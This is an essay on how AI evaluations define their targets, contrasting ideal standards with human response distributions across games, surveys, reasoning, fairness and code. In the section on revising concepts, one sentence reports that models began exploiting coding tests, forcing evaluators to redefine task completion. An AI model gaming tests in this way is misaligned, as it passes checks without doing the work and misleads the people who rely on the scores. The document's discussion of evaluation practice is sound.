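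### Do aligned models predict ideal behaviour?

The researchers conclude that alignment gives models a "normative bias". On this view, a model that learns from people's approval comes to predict behaviour that people endorse. Such predictions work in simple games, where people roughly follow the theory, but fail in repeated ones, where they bluff and retaliate. The aligned models did not do worse everywhere, as they should have if alignment had merely damaged them.

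The direct evidence for a normative bias comes from the one-shot games. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing alone, and game theorists often treat it as the rational way to play. The aligned models' predictions had an average correlation of 0.41 with the equilibrium, compared with 0.28 for the base models, while people's choices had a correlation of 0.62. Alignment therefore moved the models' predictions towards the equilibrium, but they still followed it less closely than people's choices did. We would expect the same result if aligned models simply understood the payoffs better.

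The word "normative" also covers two ideals here, equilibrium play and the behaviour that human raters approve of, and they can conflict. The researchers describe the approved behaviour as cooperative and fair, but the equilibrium of a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma is for both players to defect. They measured closeness to equilibrium only in the one-shot games, where the aligned models did better. That measurement doesn't show whether these models' errors in the repeated games lean towards equilibrium, fairness or neither.

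The change over the course of a game is better evidence that history matters. In the first round of bargaining, aligned models won 61 to 32, but from the second round on, base models won 82 to 4. In negotiation and persuasion, aligned models' first-round leads of 39 to 33 and 30 to 23 could be due to chance, but base models were again far ahead in later rounds.

However, history could help base models even if they don't represent anything like retaliation or reputation. A model that has learned only to continue text may predict a participant's tenth choice by extending the pattern of the previous nine. The researchers tried a prompt without the earlier dialogue, but at most five pairs gave usable predictions.

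Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, compared base and aligned models on a much wider range of behaviour. Their dataset, Psych-201, has transcripts of hundreds of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and nearly 26 million responses. They measured each model's log loss on people's responses. Base models predicted the responses better in almost every direct comparison, and further training made models less human-like in every domain, including economic games and risky choices.

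That seems to contradict the result for lotteries, where aligned models did better, but the two results use different measures. Log loss heavily penalizes overconfident predictions, while correlation doesn't, so an aligned model could rank the lotteries correctly and still give probabilities that are too extreme. Overconfidence can't be the whole explanation, because it wouldn't change which response a model gives the highest probability, and Binz and colleagues found that aligned models also predicted people's actual choices correctly less often. Another difference is that each of their transcripts covers a participant's whole session, so most predictions follow a long history. This would fit the finding that base models do better once a history has built up.

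The effects Binz and colleagues report are small. *Cohen's d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the data, averaged 0.11 for training on instructions and 0.14 for training on reasoning, and many psychologists regard even 0.2 as small. But the gap widened from 0.02 to 0.16 over four generations of Qwen models, even though the base models were improving.

Why would learning from human preferences make a model less like humans? Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, show that it can happen even when people write all the training responses. Let p(y) be the share of people who would give the response y, and r(y) a score for how much people like it. If a model starts as a perfect copy of people, standard preference training aims at a new distribution

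p′(y) = p(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

β sets how strongly training holds the model to its starting point, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose half of people would write a short answer and half a long one, and raters like long answers enough to triple their weight. The target distribution is then 75% long answers, a total variation distance of 0.25 from what people write. The distribution stays unchanged only if every response gets the same score.

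Yuan and colleagues then trained two models on answers that people had written and voted on in online forums. Giving more weight to either popular or unpopular answers made the models worse at predicting new human answers than weighting all answers equally. Shuffling the same weights at random among the answers to each question worsened the predictions at least as much.

So unequal weighting is enough to move a model away from human behaviour, whatever the weights favour. This makes poor predictions of that behaviour weaker evidence of a normative bias. A model can depart from what people do without moving towards what they consider ideal, as with GPT-4's samples of everyday quantities.

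Further training can also make a model more human-like if human behaviour is the target. Centaur, a model trained on an earlier collection of psychology experiments, predicted people's behaviour better on new tasks, with an average d of 0.28. Yuan and colleagues likewise got the largest improvement by training directly on human responses. Describing a person in the prompt had much less effect in Binz and colleagues' tests, where adding a participant's age, nationality, education and questionnaire results changed the fit by a d of at most 0.02 in either direction.

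### Matching a population's opinions

How well a model matches people also depends on how the evaluator gets the distribution out of it. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, asked models to reproduce how groups such as Democrats or women had answered survey questions. They scored the result by total variation, averaged over questions and groups, and obtained each model's distribution in several ways. These are the results for GPT-4:

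| Source of the distribution | Average distance from the group's answers |
|---|---|
| Probabilities of the next word | 0.550 |
| The same probabilities, adjusted for overconfidence | 0.273 |
| A written sequence of 30 sampled answers | 0.278 |
| Percentages that the model states | 0.229 |
| For comparison: every answer equally likely | 0.363 |

GPT-4's next-word probabilities did worse than a guess that all answers are equally common. The model did much better when it stated percentages. Part of the distance for the 30 sampled answers comes from the small sample, since 30 draws from the right distribution would still be 0.115 away from it on average.

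The study of games used next-word probabilities for every model. Overconfidence affects correlation less than total variation, so it probably distorted these results less, but aligned models might still have done better if they had been asked what percentage of people would accept an offer. The method should suit the use. Stated percentages are enough for predicting how a vote would split, but a simulation in which many artificial voters argue with each other needs a model that can produce individual answers in the right proportions.

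Later work finds better matches, but they remain uneven. In *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025), GPT-5 had the highest average match with survey answers from around the world, 0.86, and several older models scored nearly as high. Every model's match varied significantly between countries. *SimBench* (2025) tested 45 models on 20 datasets of group behaviour and found that even the best had limited ability, and that all did worse on specific demographic groups. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) found that adjusting a model's distributions with survey data helped much more consistently than adding demographic details to the prompt. In one test, the adjustment raised Claude 3.5's match from 66.2 to 85.2, while the demographic details lowered it slightly to 65.4.

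A model can match human answers well on average without being able to tell populations apart, because people in different countries give many similar answers. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) tests whether models can tell them apart, using ratings of 150 scenarios by more than 25,000 people in 90 societies. Each scenario places an everyday behaviour, such as laughing or flirting, in a situation such as a funeral. GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro estimated each society's average rating.

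The models' estimates varied between societies by less than half as much as the real ratings did. The models were poor at identifying which societies disapproved more of a given scenario, where the correlation between their estimates and the survey averages was only 0.23 to 0.33 on average. The correlation was much higher for kissing and flirting than for talking or reading a newspaper. Asking the questions in the local language helped only modestly, and none of the models reproduced the measured difference between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, even when asked in Arabic.

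Whether the small differences are a fault depends on the purpose of the estimates. A forecaster who is unsure about a society should stay close to the world average. If estimates have a correlation of r with the truth, squared error is lowest when they vary r times as much as the true values. The models' correlations were about 0.3, so their estimates should have varied about 30% as much as the ratings. They varied 43% to 49% as much, so by this rule the models should have made societies look even more alike. But someone who simulates 90 societies to see how norms differ would get societies that are far too similar.

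The same model can also match people on one measure and fail to on another. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) cites large studies in which models recovered some experimental findings and the direction of effects, but distorted their size and were worse at reproducing interactions between them. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) found that simulations of how people change their minds became steadily less faithful the further the simulated starting opinion was from a real person's. A researcher estimating the size of an effect therefore needs evidence that the model gets sizes right, which a match on averages doesn't provide.

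### Are people's departures from logic mistakes?

Philosophers and psychologists disagree about whether people make a mistake when their answers depart from logic and probability theory, which seem to be the obvious standard for a model that solves problems. If people haven't made a mistake, it's harder to say that a model has when it gives the same answer.

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen argued in 1981 that experiments can't show ordinary people to be fundamentally irrational. In his view, theories of good reasoning ultimately rest on people's considered intuitions about which inferences are sound. Experiments can reveal people's slips or gaps in their education, but they can't show that the underlying ability to reason is defective, because the standard for good reasoning comes from that ability.

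In 2011, Shira Elqayam and Jonathan Evans proposed that psychologists stop judging people's reasoning against norms and only describe it. Several norms often apply to the same task, and they argued that data about how people reason can't settle how people ought to reason.

Becker (2020), in *Beware the Normative Fallacy*, gives an example from software engineering. A new system has one critical bug and 19 severe ones, and the team considers the critical bug as important as four severe ones. One plan has a 90% chance of fixing the critical bug. The other has a 33% chance of fixing all 20. Counting the critical bug as 1 and each severe bug as ¼, the expected values are

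first plan: 0.9 × 1 = 0.9

second plan: 0.33 × (1 + 19/4) ≈ 1.9

Becker expects many people to choose the first plan, which is an error by this calculation, but they might give good reasons for it. Fixing the critical bug could help the team understand the others, reduce stress and be easier to explain to the people who depend on the system. Becker uses the term *normative fallacy* for treating a theory of how people should decide as a description of how they do. A researcher who asks "How did you weight the factors?" commits this fallacy, because participants will supply weights even if they never used any.

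The example is persuasive about research methods but weaker as a case against the standard. If fixing one bug helps with the rest, the calculation left out some of the first plan's value, and including it could reverse the result while still using expected value. Becker also cites Gary Klein's field studies, in which experienced firefighters and other professionals rarely compared options. They thought of one plausible action, imagined how it would turn out, and used it if it seemed good enough. These experts don't follow the textbook procedure, but they may still reach the same decision it would produce.

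Critics of Cohen's view point to differences between people. Keith Stanovich and Richard West found that people who scored higher on tests of cognitive ability were more likely to give the textbook answer on many reasoning tasks, though not all. That would be surprising if the other answers were equally good. A defender can reply that ability tests and reasoning tasks both reward ignoring context, so scores on the two would correlate even if ignoring context were sometimes unwise.

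An evaluator doesn't need to settle whether people are rational. Elqayam and Evans were writing about the science of human thinking, and their advice suits someone who wants a model to stand in for people. But someone who relies on a model's advice about the 20 bugs still needs to know whether that advice is good. The dispute does show that the evaluator has to defend the standard, including what it leaves out, before counting a departure from it as a failure.

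### Mistakes that models share with people

The problem is easiest to see with *content effects*, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its content is believable instead of by its logical structure. Consider two arguments:

- All trees have roots. Oaks have roots. Therefore oaks are trees.
- All trees have roots. Grasses have roots. Therefore grasses are trees.

Both arguments have the same form, and neither is valid. People are more likely to accept an argument like the one about oaks because its conclusion is true.

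Andrew Lampinen, Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues found in 2024 that language models have the same tendency, according to *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025). They found it in arguments like these and in the *Wason selection task*, which involves choosing which cards to turn over to test an if-then rule. Later studies found it in other kinds of logical inference.

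If 60% of people call the argument about oaks valid and 20% say the same of the one about grasses, a model that reproduces those percentages would be useful for simulating people but not for teaching logic. As with popular misconceptions, a model can't do both with the same answers.

Measuring only the content effect can also hide errors. A model that calls each argument valid 40% of the time, whether or not the argument is believable, has no content effect, but it is still often wrong.

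Cohen's view does little to defend someone who accepts only the argument about oaks. Once they see that the two arguments have the same form, their judgments conflict, and considered intuition would probably reject both. A better defence is that they were judging whether the conclusion is true. That is what people want to know in ordinary conversation, and it makes sense to use what they know about oaks to decide. If the prompt asks only whether the argument is "good", a model that accepts it may have understood the request as most users would intend it. Accepting the argument is clearly wrong only if the prompt asks whether the conclusion follows from the premises alone.

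Models still had content effects in late 2025. Most of the models tested in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) did better when logic agreed with intuition. But Binz and colleagues cite several studies in which human-like biases tended to disappear from newer models with more training. In their own data, reasoning was one of the two domains where this training most reduced the models' resemblance to people, and they suggest that it replaces human shortcuts with correct answers. Both findings could be true if the effect has shrunk but not disappeared. These studies predate the strongest models of autumn 2026, which may have smaller content effects or none.

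Developers can avoid the problem by not using the language model to judge validity. In *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), an entry in a reasoning competition, a language model only translates each sentence into a logical formula. A theorem prover then checks whether the conclusion follows. The prover has no information about oaks or grasses, so believability can affect the result only through a bad translation. Such a system would be useful for checking arguments but not for predicting what people think of them.

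### Which people should a model be compared with?

Even evaluators who want correct answers often report a human score for comparison, and how well a model compares can depend on which people they choose. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles in which the test-taker works out a rule from a few examples and applies it to a new case. The people who took the test averaged 60%, but each task was solved by at least two of them. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5% in July 2026, far above the human average, but it failed tasks that some people can solve.

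The 100% is the group's combined score, not any one person's. Suppose there are three tasks and three people, and each person solves a different pair of tasks. Their average score is 67%, but each task is solved by two of them. This shows that the tasks are within human ability, which is useful for checking that they aren't broken, but it doesn't show that any individual could match a model that solves 92.5% of them.

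The standard is the correct solution to each puzzle, not either of these figures. By that standard, GPT-5.6 Sol failed 7.5% of the test, however well people do. The average of 60% is not a reference distribution either, because a model very unlike people could also score 60% by failing the puzzles they find easy and solving the ones they find hard. To test whether a model resembles people, an evaluator would need to know which tasks people failed and what wrong answers they gave.

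*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for evaluations of chemical and biological risks, recommends that evaluators report the number of participants in any human baseline, their qualifications, how they were recruited, how much time they had, and any important differences between their test and the model's. If there is no human baseline, the report should explain why. These details would have made it obvious that TruthfulQA's human score came from a single person.

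When the task is to predict other people, an evaluator can also ask people to make the same predictions. Meister and colleagues had crowd workers estimate how different groups would answer survey questions. People aren't necessarily good at this. Eriksson and colleagues cite a study in which models estimated American norms more accurately than most human participants did. A model can therefore predict people better than most people do and still be too inaccurate to replace a survey.

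A model of human behaviour can also be compared with how consistently people answer the same question twice. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes research in which simulations of individuals matched those people's answers to economics experiments 88% as accurately as the people reproduced their own earlier answers. If people change a fifth of their answers within a fortnight, for example, a model that predicts 80% of them may have little room to improve. Perfect agreement would be the wrong target for such a model, but a logic tutor should get every answer right even if no person does.

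## Which definition suits which evaluation?

A model that stands in for survey respondents should answer as people do, and a logic tutor should give correct answers. Many evaluations have a less obvious aim. For these, there is a general argument for defining concepts by ideals and another for defining them by what people actually do or say.

### The argument for ideals

The argument for ideals goes like this:

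- People use evaluations to decide whether to rely on a model.
- They can rely on it only if its outputs meet some standard.
- Actual instances often fall short of that standard.
- So an evaluation that scores a model against actual instances rewards it for copying their defects.

Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, describe how some US healthcare models pick patients for programmes that offer extra help with complex illnesses. The programmes are meant for the patients with the greatest needs, but many of the models predict how much a patient's care will cost. Care costs less for people who have trouble getting it than for equally ill people who get it easily. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues found that only 18% of the patients picked by one of these models were Black, and that Black and white patients with similar predicted costs were not equally healthy. A model that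 predicted every patient's costs correctly would get a perfect score and still miss people who needed help.

The argument's premise that evaluations guide use is true of most evaluations, but not all. A researcher may test a model to learn what people write online, without intending to rely on its answers. And for someone who wants to forecast a vote, the standard is itself a match between the model's outputs and the distribution of votes people will cast.

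The claim that outputs must meet "some standard" also leaves open whose standard it is. Jacobs and Wallach discuss COMPAS, a system that scores how likely US defendants are to reoffend. Journalists found that it wrongly scored Black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants. Its developer replied that a high score meant the same chance of reoffending for both groups. A system generally can't satisfy both standards if the groups reoffend at different rates, as an invented example shows:

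| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 100 | 100 |
| Will reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Scored high risk | 50 | 20 |
| Scored high risk and will reoffend | 40 | 16 |
| Share of high-risk scores that are right | 80% | 80% |
| Share of non-reoffenders wrongly scored high risk | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 80 (5%) |

A high score means the same thing in both groups, but harmless people in Group A are four times as likely to get one. Jacobs and Wallach argue that such disputes are about values, even though they look like disagreements about formulas, and that the mathematics hides the choice from the people it affects.

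Even when researchers agree on an ideal, they must decide what it requires before they can measure it. In *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, Fazelpour and Lipton (2020) discuss the ideal that race or sex should be irrelevant to a decision. One researcher may require decisions to be statistically independent of group membership, while another may require membership to have no causal effect on them. The same case can meet one requirement and fail the other, and researchers need a model of how the data arose to check the causal one.

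Whether actual instances fall short of the ideal depends on the task. People rarely mislabel a clear photograph of a truck, so their labels can stand in for the standard. Popular misconceptions and medical bills are poor substitutes for it. People who use a score against actual instances endorse the defects in those instances only if they read the score as a measure of quality. Evaluators can prevent this by describing the score as, for example, "resemblance to past costs", though people who quote a score often omit the description.

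### Can an ideal misdirect?

Fazelpour and Lipton object to how most work on fair algorithms uses ideals. They argue that it is a small-scale version of *ideal theory*, in which political philosophers first describe a perfectly just world and then treat injustice as distance from it. Researchers likewise pick an equality that a fair world would have and adjust a model until the inequality shrinks. Non-ideal theorists instead start with actual complaints, look for their causes, and ask who should do something about them.

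An evaluation based on an ideal can miss problems that the ideal doesn't cover. Suppose a judge denies parole to everyone, regardless of the facts. Measures that compare groups would show no problem, because the judge treats all groups alike, but prisoners who deserved parole have a serious complaint.

Moving towards an ideal can also make matters worse. Even if race would make no difference to anyone's treatment in a perfectly just society, an unjust society shouldn't necessarily stop taking race into account, because that would also block attempts to repair past injustice. Lipton and other colleagues found a similar problem with algorithms that must ignore sex but admit women and men at equal rates. On data from a graduate programme in computer science, such an algorithm equalised the rates by favouring subfields that more women chose. This disadvantaged women who applied to work on machine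 learning, a subfield with few women.

Distance from an ideal also doesn't show who is responsible for the gap. If unequal schools lead to unequal hiring, an employer can't tell from the size of the gap how much of it to correct.

These are good reasons not to treat one measured gap as a guide to action. They are weaker reasons to do without standards, because the complaint against the judge also relies on a standard of what each prisoner deserves. Fazelpour and Lipton don't want to abandon ideals either. In non-ideal theory, an ideal is a hypothesis about what would solve a problem, and people revise it if it doesn't. An evaluator could do the same by checking whether models with higher scores cause fewer complaints once people use them.

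An ideal that no model can reach is still useful for ranking models if getting closer to it is an improvement, which isn't guaranteed. The ideal answer to a medical question might be complete, clear and correct. An answer that is complete and clear but gives the wrong dose has two of these qualities, yet it is less safe than "ask a pharmacist", which is incomplete. The evaluator has to specify which shortcomings matter most, because the ideal alone doesn't determine this.

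### The argument for distributions

The opposing argument also has three premises:

- People share no ideal for many concepts, such as hatefulness or a good joke.
- What a word means depends on how people use it.
- Evaluators can observe how often people make each judgment, whatever their own values are.
- So evaluators should define these concepts by people's actual judgments.

An evaluation may not need a shared ideal, which people often lack. For example, a company can test whether a model applies its hate speech policy even if half the public dislikes the policy. People who disagree about hard cases may also agree about most others.

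The premise about use goes back to Wittgenstein, but it doesn't always favour distribution-based definitions. People call some popular beliefs false, so defining "true" as "what most people say" would misdescribe how they use the word. The same goes for "valid" as logicians use it. The premise gives more support to a distribution-based definition of "polite", because what is polite in a place depends on what people there accept. In *On Travelling Concepts*, Stokhof (2025) defends a Wittgenstein-inspired view that is pluralist about concepts but not relativist. An evaluator can likewise accept that people use a word in several ways without treating every use as equally suitable for a test.

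Frequencies are also harder to observe than the argument suggests. Surveys record how often people choose each option on a fixed list, but *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) points out that it isn't clear anyone has such data for many open-ended questions. Sometimes the observable events also differ from the ones the evaluator cares about. COMPAS counts a new arrest within two years as reoffending, so its measure includes false arrests and omits crimes that lead to no arrest.

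Critics of distribution-based definitions also object that they preserve existing faults. If a harmful opinion is common, a model that matches the population will express it often. Sorensen and colleagues suggest limiting the model to a range of reasonable answers. If p(x) is the share of people who give answer x, and p(I) the share who give any acceptable answer, the new target for each acceptable answer is

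p(x) / p(I)

Suppose 50% of people give one acceptable answer, 30% give another, and 20% give a harmful one. Removing the harmful answer and rescaling the other two gives a target of 62.5% and 37.5%. The target's total variation distance from the population is 0.2, the smallest possible for a model that always gives acceptable answers. This is a good compromise when a question has several acceptable answers, but the evaluator needs a standard for what is acceptable, so the evaluation no longer relies on frequencies alone.

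The results also depend on whom the evaluator asks. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, warn that if most annotators don't notice antisemitic tropes, a system trained on their judgments will almost certainly cause harm. One remedy is to ask the people most at risk, who often know more about the harm. This is sensible, but it treats their judgments as evidence of what is harmful, not as the definition of it. The results also depend on when people are asked. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes the preferences used in training as a static snapshot, and so is a survey that an evaluator uses for years. Repeating the survey solves this problem but adds expense. Written standards go out of date too, and a new survey isn't enough to update them.

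The most basic objection is that frequencies don't show what anyone ought to do. Most landlords may reject a group of applicants, but that is no reason for a model to reject them. A defender can answer that evaluators should instead survey what people think landlords should do. This is much better, but majorities have approved of unjust practices. The defender might then ask how else anyone could find out what is right. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues concede that people ultimately have to judge even formal theories of reasoning. People's judgments are therefore important evidence for a standard, but other evidence, such as an inconsistency or an overlooked harm, can outweigh them.

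### From a broad concept to a test

Neither argument settles which definition to use in general. An evaluator has to choose one for a particular test, and Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, divide this work into steps adapted from political science. Their main example is text that demeans social groups:

1. The *background concept* includes everything people might mean by demeaning text, about any group.
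2. The *systematized concept* is an explicit definition. It names particular groups and says what to look for, such as text that compares them to animals, objects or diseases.
3. The *measurement instruments* are the practical means of finding these patterns, such as instructions for annotators, a classifier, or a rule for adding up the counts.
4. The *measurements* are the results of applying the instruments to a sample of the model's outputs.

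The choice between an ideal and a distribution belongs in the second step. The list of patterns is a standard, but an evaluator could instead define demeaning text by how many members of a group find it demeaning. The same annotators might be hired under either definition. An annotator who is applying the list and overlooks a comparison to an animal has made a mistake, whereas under the group-based definition, the annotators' reactions are what the evaluator wants to measure.

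Wallach and colleagues complain that machine learning researchers often go straight from a broad concept to an instrument for measuring it, without first defining the concept. They cite two widely used tests of stereotyping, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, whose crowd workers had to rely on their own ideas of a stereotype. Workers may disagree, for example, about whether a true generalization about a group can be a stereotype. Writing the definition down first lets people without technical training object to it. Disabled people might point out that the patterns it lists omit text that calls them "inspirational".

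Jacobs and Wallach describe seven kinds of evidence that a test has construct validity:

| Kind of validity | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the results look plausible? | One teacher's score for effectiveness rose from 6 to 96 out of 100 in a year, which doesn't. |
| Content | Does the test cover the concept and nothing else? | Arrest records omit crimes that lead to no arrest. |
| Convergent | Does it agree with sound measures of the same concept? | A teacher got a low score despite excellent reviews from her principal, colleagues and pupils' parents. |
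| Discriminant | Does it pick up something it shouldn't? | Predicted care costs partly reflected patients' access to care. |
| Predictive | Does it predict related facts that weren't used to build it? | Patients with similar predicted costs differed in health. |
| Hypothesis | Does it support what researchers already know? | A measure of social status should show that people of low status tend to have worse health. |
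| Consequential | What happens when people use it? | Schools that relied on teachers' scores encouraged them to "teach to the test". |

These checks can mislead if the evaluator applies them mechanically. COMPAS scores would probably agree with those of other systems that also count arrests as crimes, and this agreement would look like convergent validity. A *reliable* test, meaning one that gives the same result when repeated, can still be wrong every time.

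In a review of 445 benchmarks by Bean and colleagues, only 53.4% of the articles gave any evidence for construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Exact matching was the most common scoring method, used at least partly by 81.3% of the benchmarks and exclusively by 40.7%. It suits questions with one right answer, but for subjective labels the reviewers recommend scores that account for variation in the labels.

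They also found that 12.3% of the benchmarks took their items only from data that was easy to get. This can distort a test even when every answer is correct. For example, exams that don't allow calculators use numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on them wouldn't predict how it handles larger numbers.

The percentages are approximate. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also stops in 2024 and leaves out tests that companies publish without peer review. But the problem seems to persist, as *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) still describes attention to construct validity in AI evaluation as limited.

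### Revising a concept on purpose

Sometimes no existing definition suits the evaluation. Philosophers call assessing concepts and deliberately improving them *conceptual engineering*. Köhler and Veluwenkamp (2024), in *Conceptual Engineering*, argue that a concept's normative functions, roughly the things it lets people do that matter, should guide this work.

A well-known example is Sally Haslanger's 2000 paper on gender and race. She asked what concept of "woman" would help fight injustice, not only how people use the word. She answered, roughly, that women are people whom society subordinates because of real or imagined bodily features that others take as signs of a female role in reproduction. Critics object that this excludes any woman who isn't subordinated.

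Haslanger chose her definition for a moral purpose, but it describes people's actual position in society rather than an ideal, since she didn't think that women should be subordinated. A definition can therefore be chosen for normative reasons without being normative itself. Similarly, someone who opposes discrimination has a moral reason to test whether models can accurately estimate how often it happens, and that test needs real frequencies.

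*Good classification matters* (Köhler, 2025) argues that data scientists do conceptual engineering throughout their work because they decide how to classify things. Choosing "future cost" as the target for a model that should find patients in need is such a decision, even if no one discusses it. Rudolph and colleagues (2025) argue that conceptual engineering can also guide attempts to remove bias from language models, including training on human feedback. If developers ask raters to prefer the less biased answer, the raters need to know whether "biased" means different from each group's actual share or from equal shares.

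A concept that used to work well can also need revision because circumstances have changed. Hopster and Löhr (2023), in *Conceptual Engineering and Philosophy of Technology*, call this adaptation and distinguish it from improving a defective concept. For example, evaluators who defined completing a coding task as passing its tests had to revise that definition once models began exploiting the tests.

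A drawback of revising a definition is that scores under the new one aren't comparable with scores under the old one. *Fixing Foundational Concepts in Machine Learning* therefore considers what a revised concept needs to spread within and beyond the field. Until other researchers adopt the new definition, an evaluator can score the same outputs under both, so that readers can tell whether a score changed because the model improved or because the definition changed.

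### Standards for a role and matches with a population

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues partly answer the question of whose standard to use. They propose judging a system with a particular task or role by the criteria appropriate to that role, instead of by one person's preferences or by morality as a whole. They think much current training already works this way in practice. When annotators compare two answers, they usually judge how helpful, harmless or truthful each one is, rather than which they would like for themselves, so their choices are evidence about those standards.

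Specifying a model's role narrows the disagreement. People with different views of a good life can agree that a translator should preserve the meaning of a text, including parts the translator dislikes. The role also explains why a model that stands in for survey respondents should aim to match people.

An ideal is harder to define for general-purpose assistants, because their role covers so many tasks. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that a good assistant admits uncertainty about what a person wants, respects their values and autonomy, and may refuse to harm others, but they leave it to society to settle the ideal. Some roles also differ between employers. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) compares models across organisations' decisions. In one area, models with similarly accurate outputs differed widely in how well they followed the organisation's way of deciding. The paper concludes that checking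 only the outputs can hide whose values a model is applying.

A model that stands in for a population needs to be what Sorensen and colleagues call *distributionally pluralistic*, which means it is as likely to give each answer as that population is. They recommend this for simulating groups and trying out surveys, but not where developers need tight control over a model's behaviour. They also advise evaluators to compare whole distributions instead of averages. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) names OpinionsQA, which uses survey questions, as a common benchmark for this.

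A user who asks for advice on a disputed question gets little help from one randomly drawn opinion, even if the model draws opinions in the right proportions. Sorensen and colleagues call a model *Overton pluralistic* if it presents all the reasonable answers. They count an answer as reasonable if suggestive evidence supports it or a significant part of the population agrees with it. This definition works for questions of taste or policy, but for factual questions the popularity criterion would let in common misconceptions, so an evaluator should rely on the evidence alone.

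### Five kinds of task

The table applies these distinctions to five common evaluations.

| Task | Purpose | Target | Standard or population | Score | Error caused by the wrong choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | Decide whether users can rely on the answers | Ideal | The answer is true on the best evidence | Share of true answers, with a penalty for false ones | Popular misconceptions count as correct |
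| Content moderation | Apply a platform's rules | Ideal | The written policy | Wrongful removals and missed violations, reported separately | The model enforces annotators' tastes instead of the policy |
| Opinion simulation | Estimate how a group would answer a survey | Distribution | A named population at a stated date | Distance between the two sets of answers | A divided population looks unanimous or unusually sensible |
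| Predicting discrimination | Estimate how often people treat groups unequally | Distribution | Decisions recorded in a named place and period | Error in the predicted gap between groups | A model that assumes everyone is fair gets full marks |
| Code | Get software that works | Ideal | The specification | Share of tasks solved, using tests that accept any correct solution | Correct code fails because it differs from one programmer's |

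A factual question can be about a distribution. "Do most people in this country support the death penalty?" has a true answer that depends on people's opinions, but the model should still give that answer every time. If 60% support it, a model that answers "yes" 60% of the time is wrong the other 40% of the time.

*Content moderation* is less clear-cut when the policy refers to people's reactions. Under US obscenity law, for example, whether a work is obscene depends partly on how the average person would judge it by contemporary community standards. A moderator applying this kind of rule needs evidence of what the community thinks, so the standard includes a reference distribution. If the rule instead prohibits threats, a survey of users can't show that a threat is permitted. If the system is meant to reproduce people's judgments of violations, the labels should also come from people who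 judge violations directly, as the experiment by Balagopalan and colleagues showed.

In *opinion simulation*, the evaluator must decide how much detail the user needs. If a campaign only wants to know which side will win, a model can be useful even if its predicted margin is slightly wrong. Someone who studies polarization needs the whole distribution, because an average can hide a split. Removing unpopular or offensive answers would distort the estimate, so the limit on acceptable answers shouldn't apply to this test.

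A test of *predicting discrimination* should penalise a model for overstating discrimination as well as for missing it. Suppose researchers send out matched applications, and 12% of those from one group lead to an interview, compared with 8% from another. A model that predicts 12% for both groups misses the gap of 4 percentage points, while a model that predicts 20% and 5% overstates it by 11 points. The second model would score higher on a benchmark that only checks whether a model predicts unequal treatment. If the same model will also choose between applicants, its decisions need a separate test.

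For *code*, the specification rarely mentions everything the user wants. A program can pass every test and still be impossible for anyone else to maintain. The project's existing code is useful evidence of what the specification leaves out, because maintainers usually want new code to follow the same conventions, though with fewer bugs. An evaluator can therefore use actual instances to judge a solution's style and the specification to judge whether it works.

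### When to report both scores

Reporting both scores is worthwhile when each would affect a decision. Suppose a moderation model applies a policy correctly to 95% of posts, but users agree with only 60% of its decisions. Training the model to follow the policy better would do little to reduce the disagreement, so the company has to change the policy or explain it. If the company had measured only accuracy, it would have missed this problem, and if it had measured only agreement, it might have blamed the model.

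Both scores also help explain a model's errors. Two models may each answer 70% of factual questions correctly, with one repeating popular misconceptions and the other getting obscure calculations wrong. Comparing their wrong answers with people's would show the difference. The misconceptions may do more harm, because users who share them won't notice the errors.

If people dispute the standard itself, an evaluator can report how a model performs under each version and how many people hold that version. Readers can then apply the version they accept, though this doesn't settle which one is right.

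An evaluation doesn't need a second score when its purpose is clear and the second score couldn't change anyone's decision. For example, someone choosing a calculator doesn't need to know how closely its mistakes resemble those of schoolchildren.

Evaluators shouldn't average the two scores. On the question about a misconception that 70% of people share, a model that always tells the truth and one that copies people exactly would both average 0.35, although the first would be good for looking up facts and the second for simulating the public.
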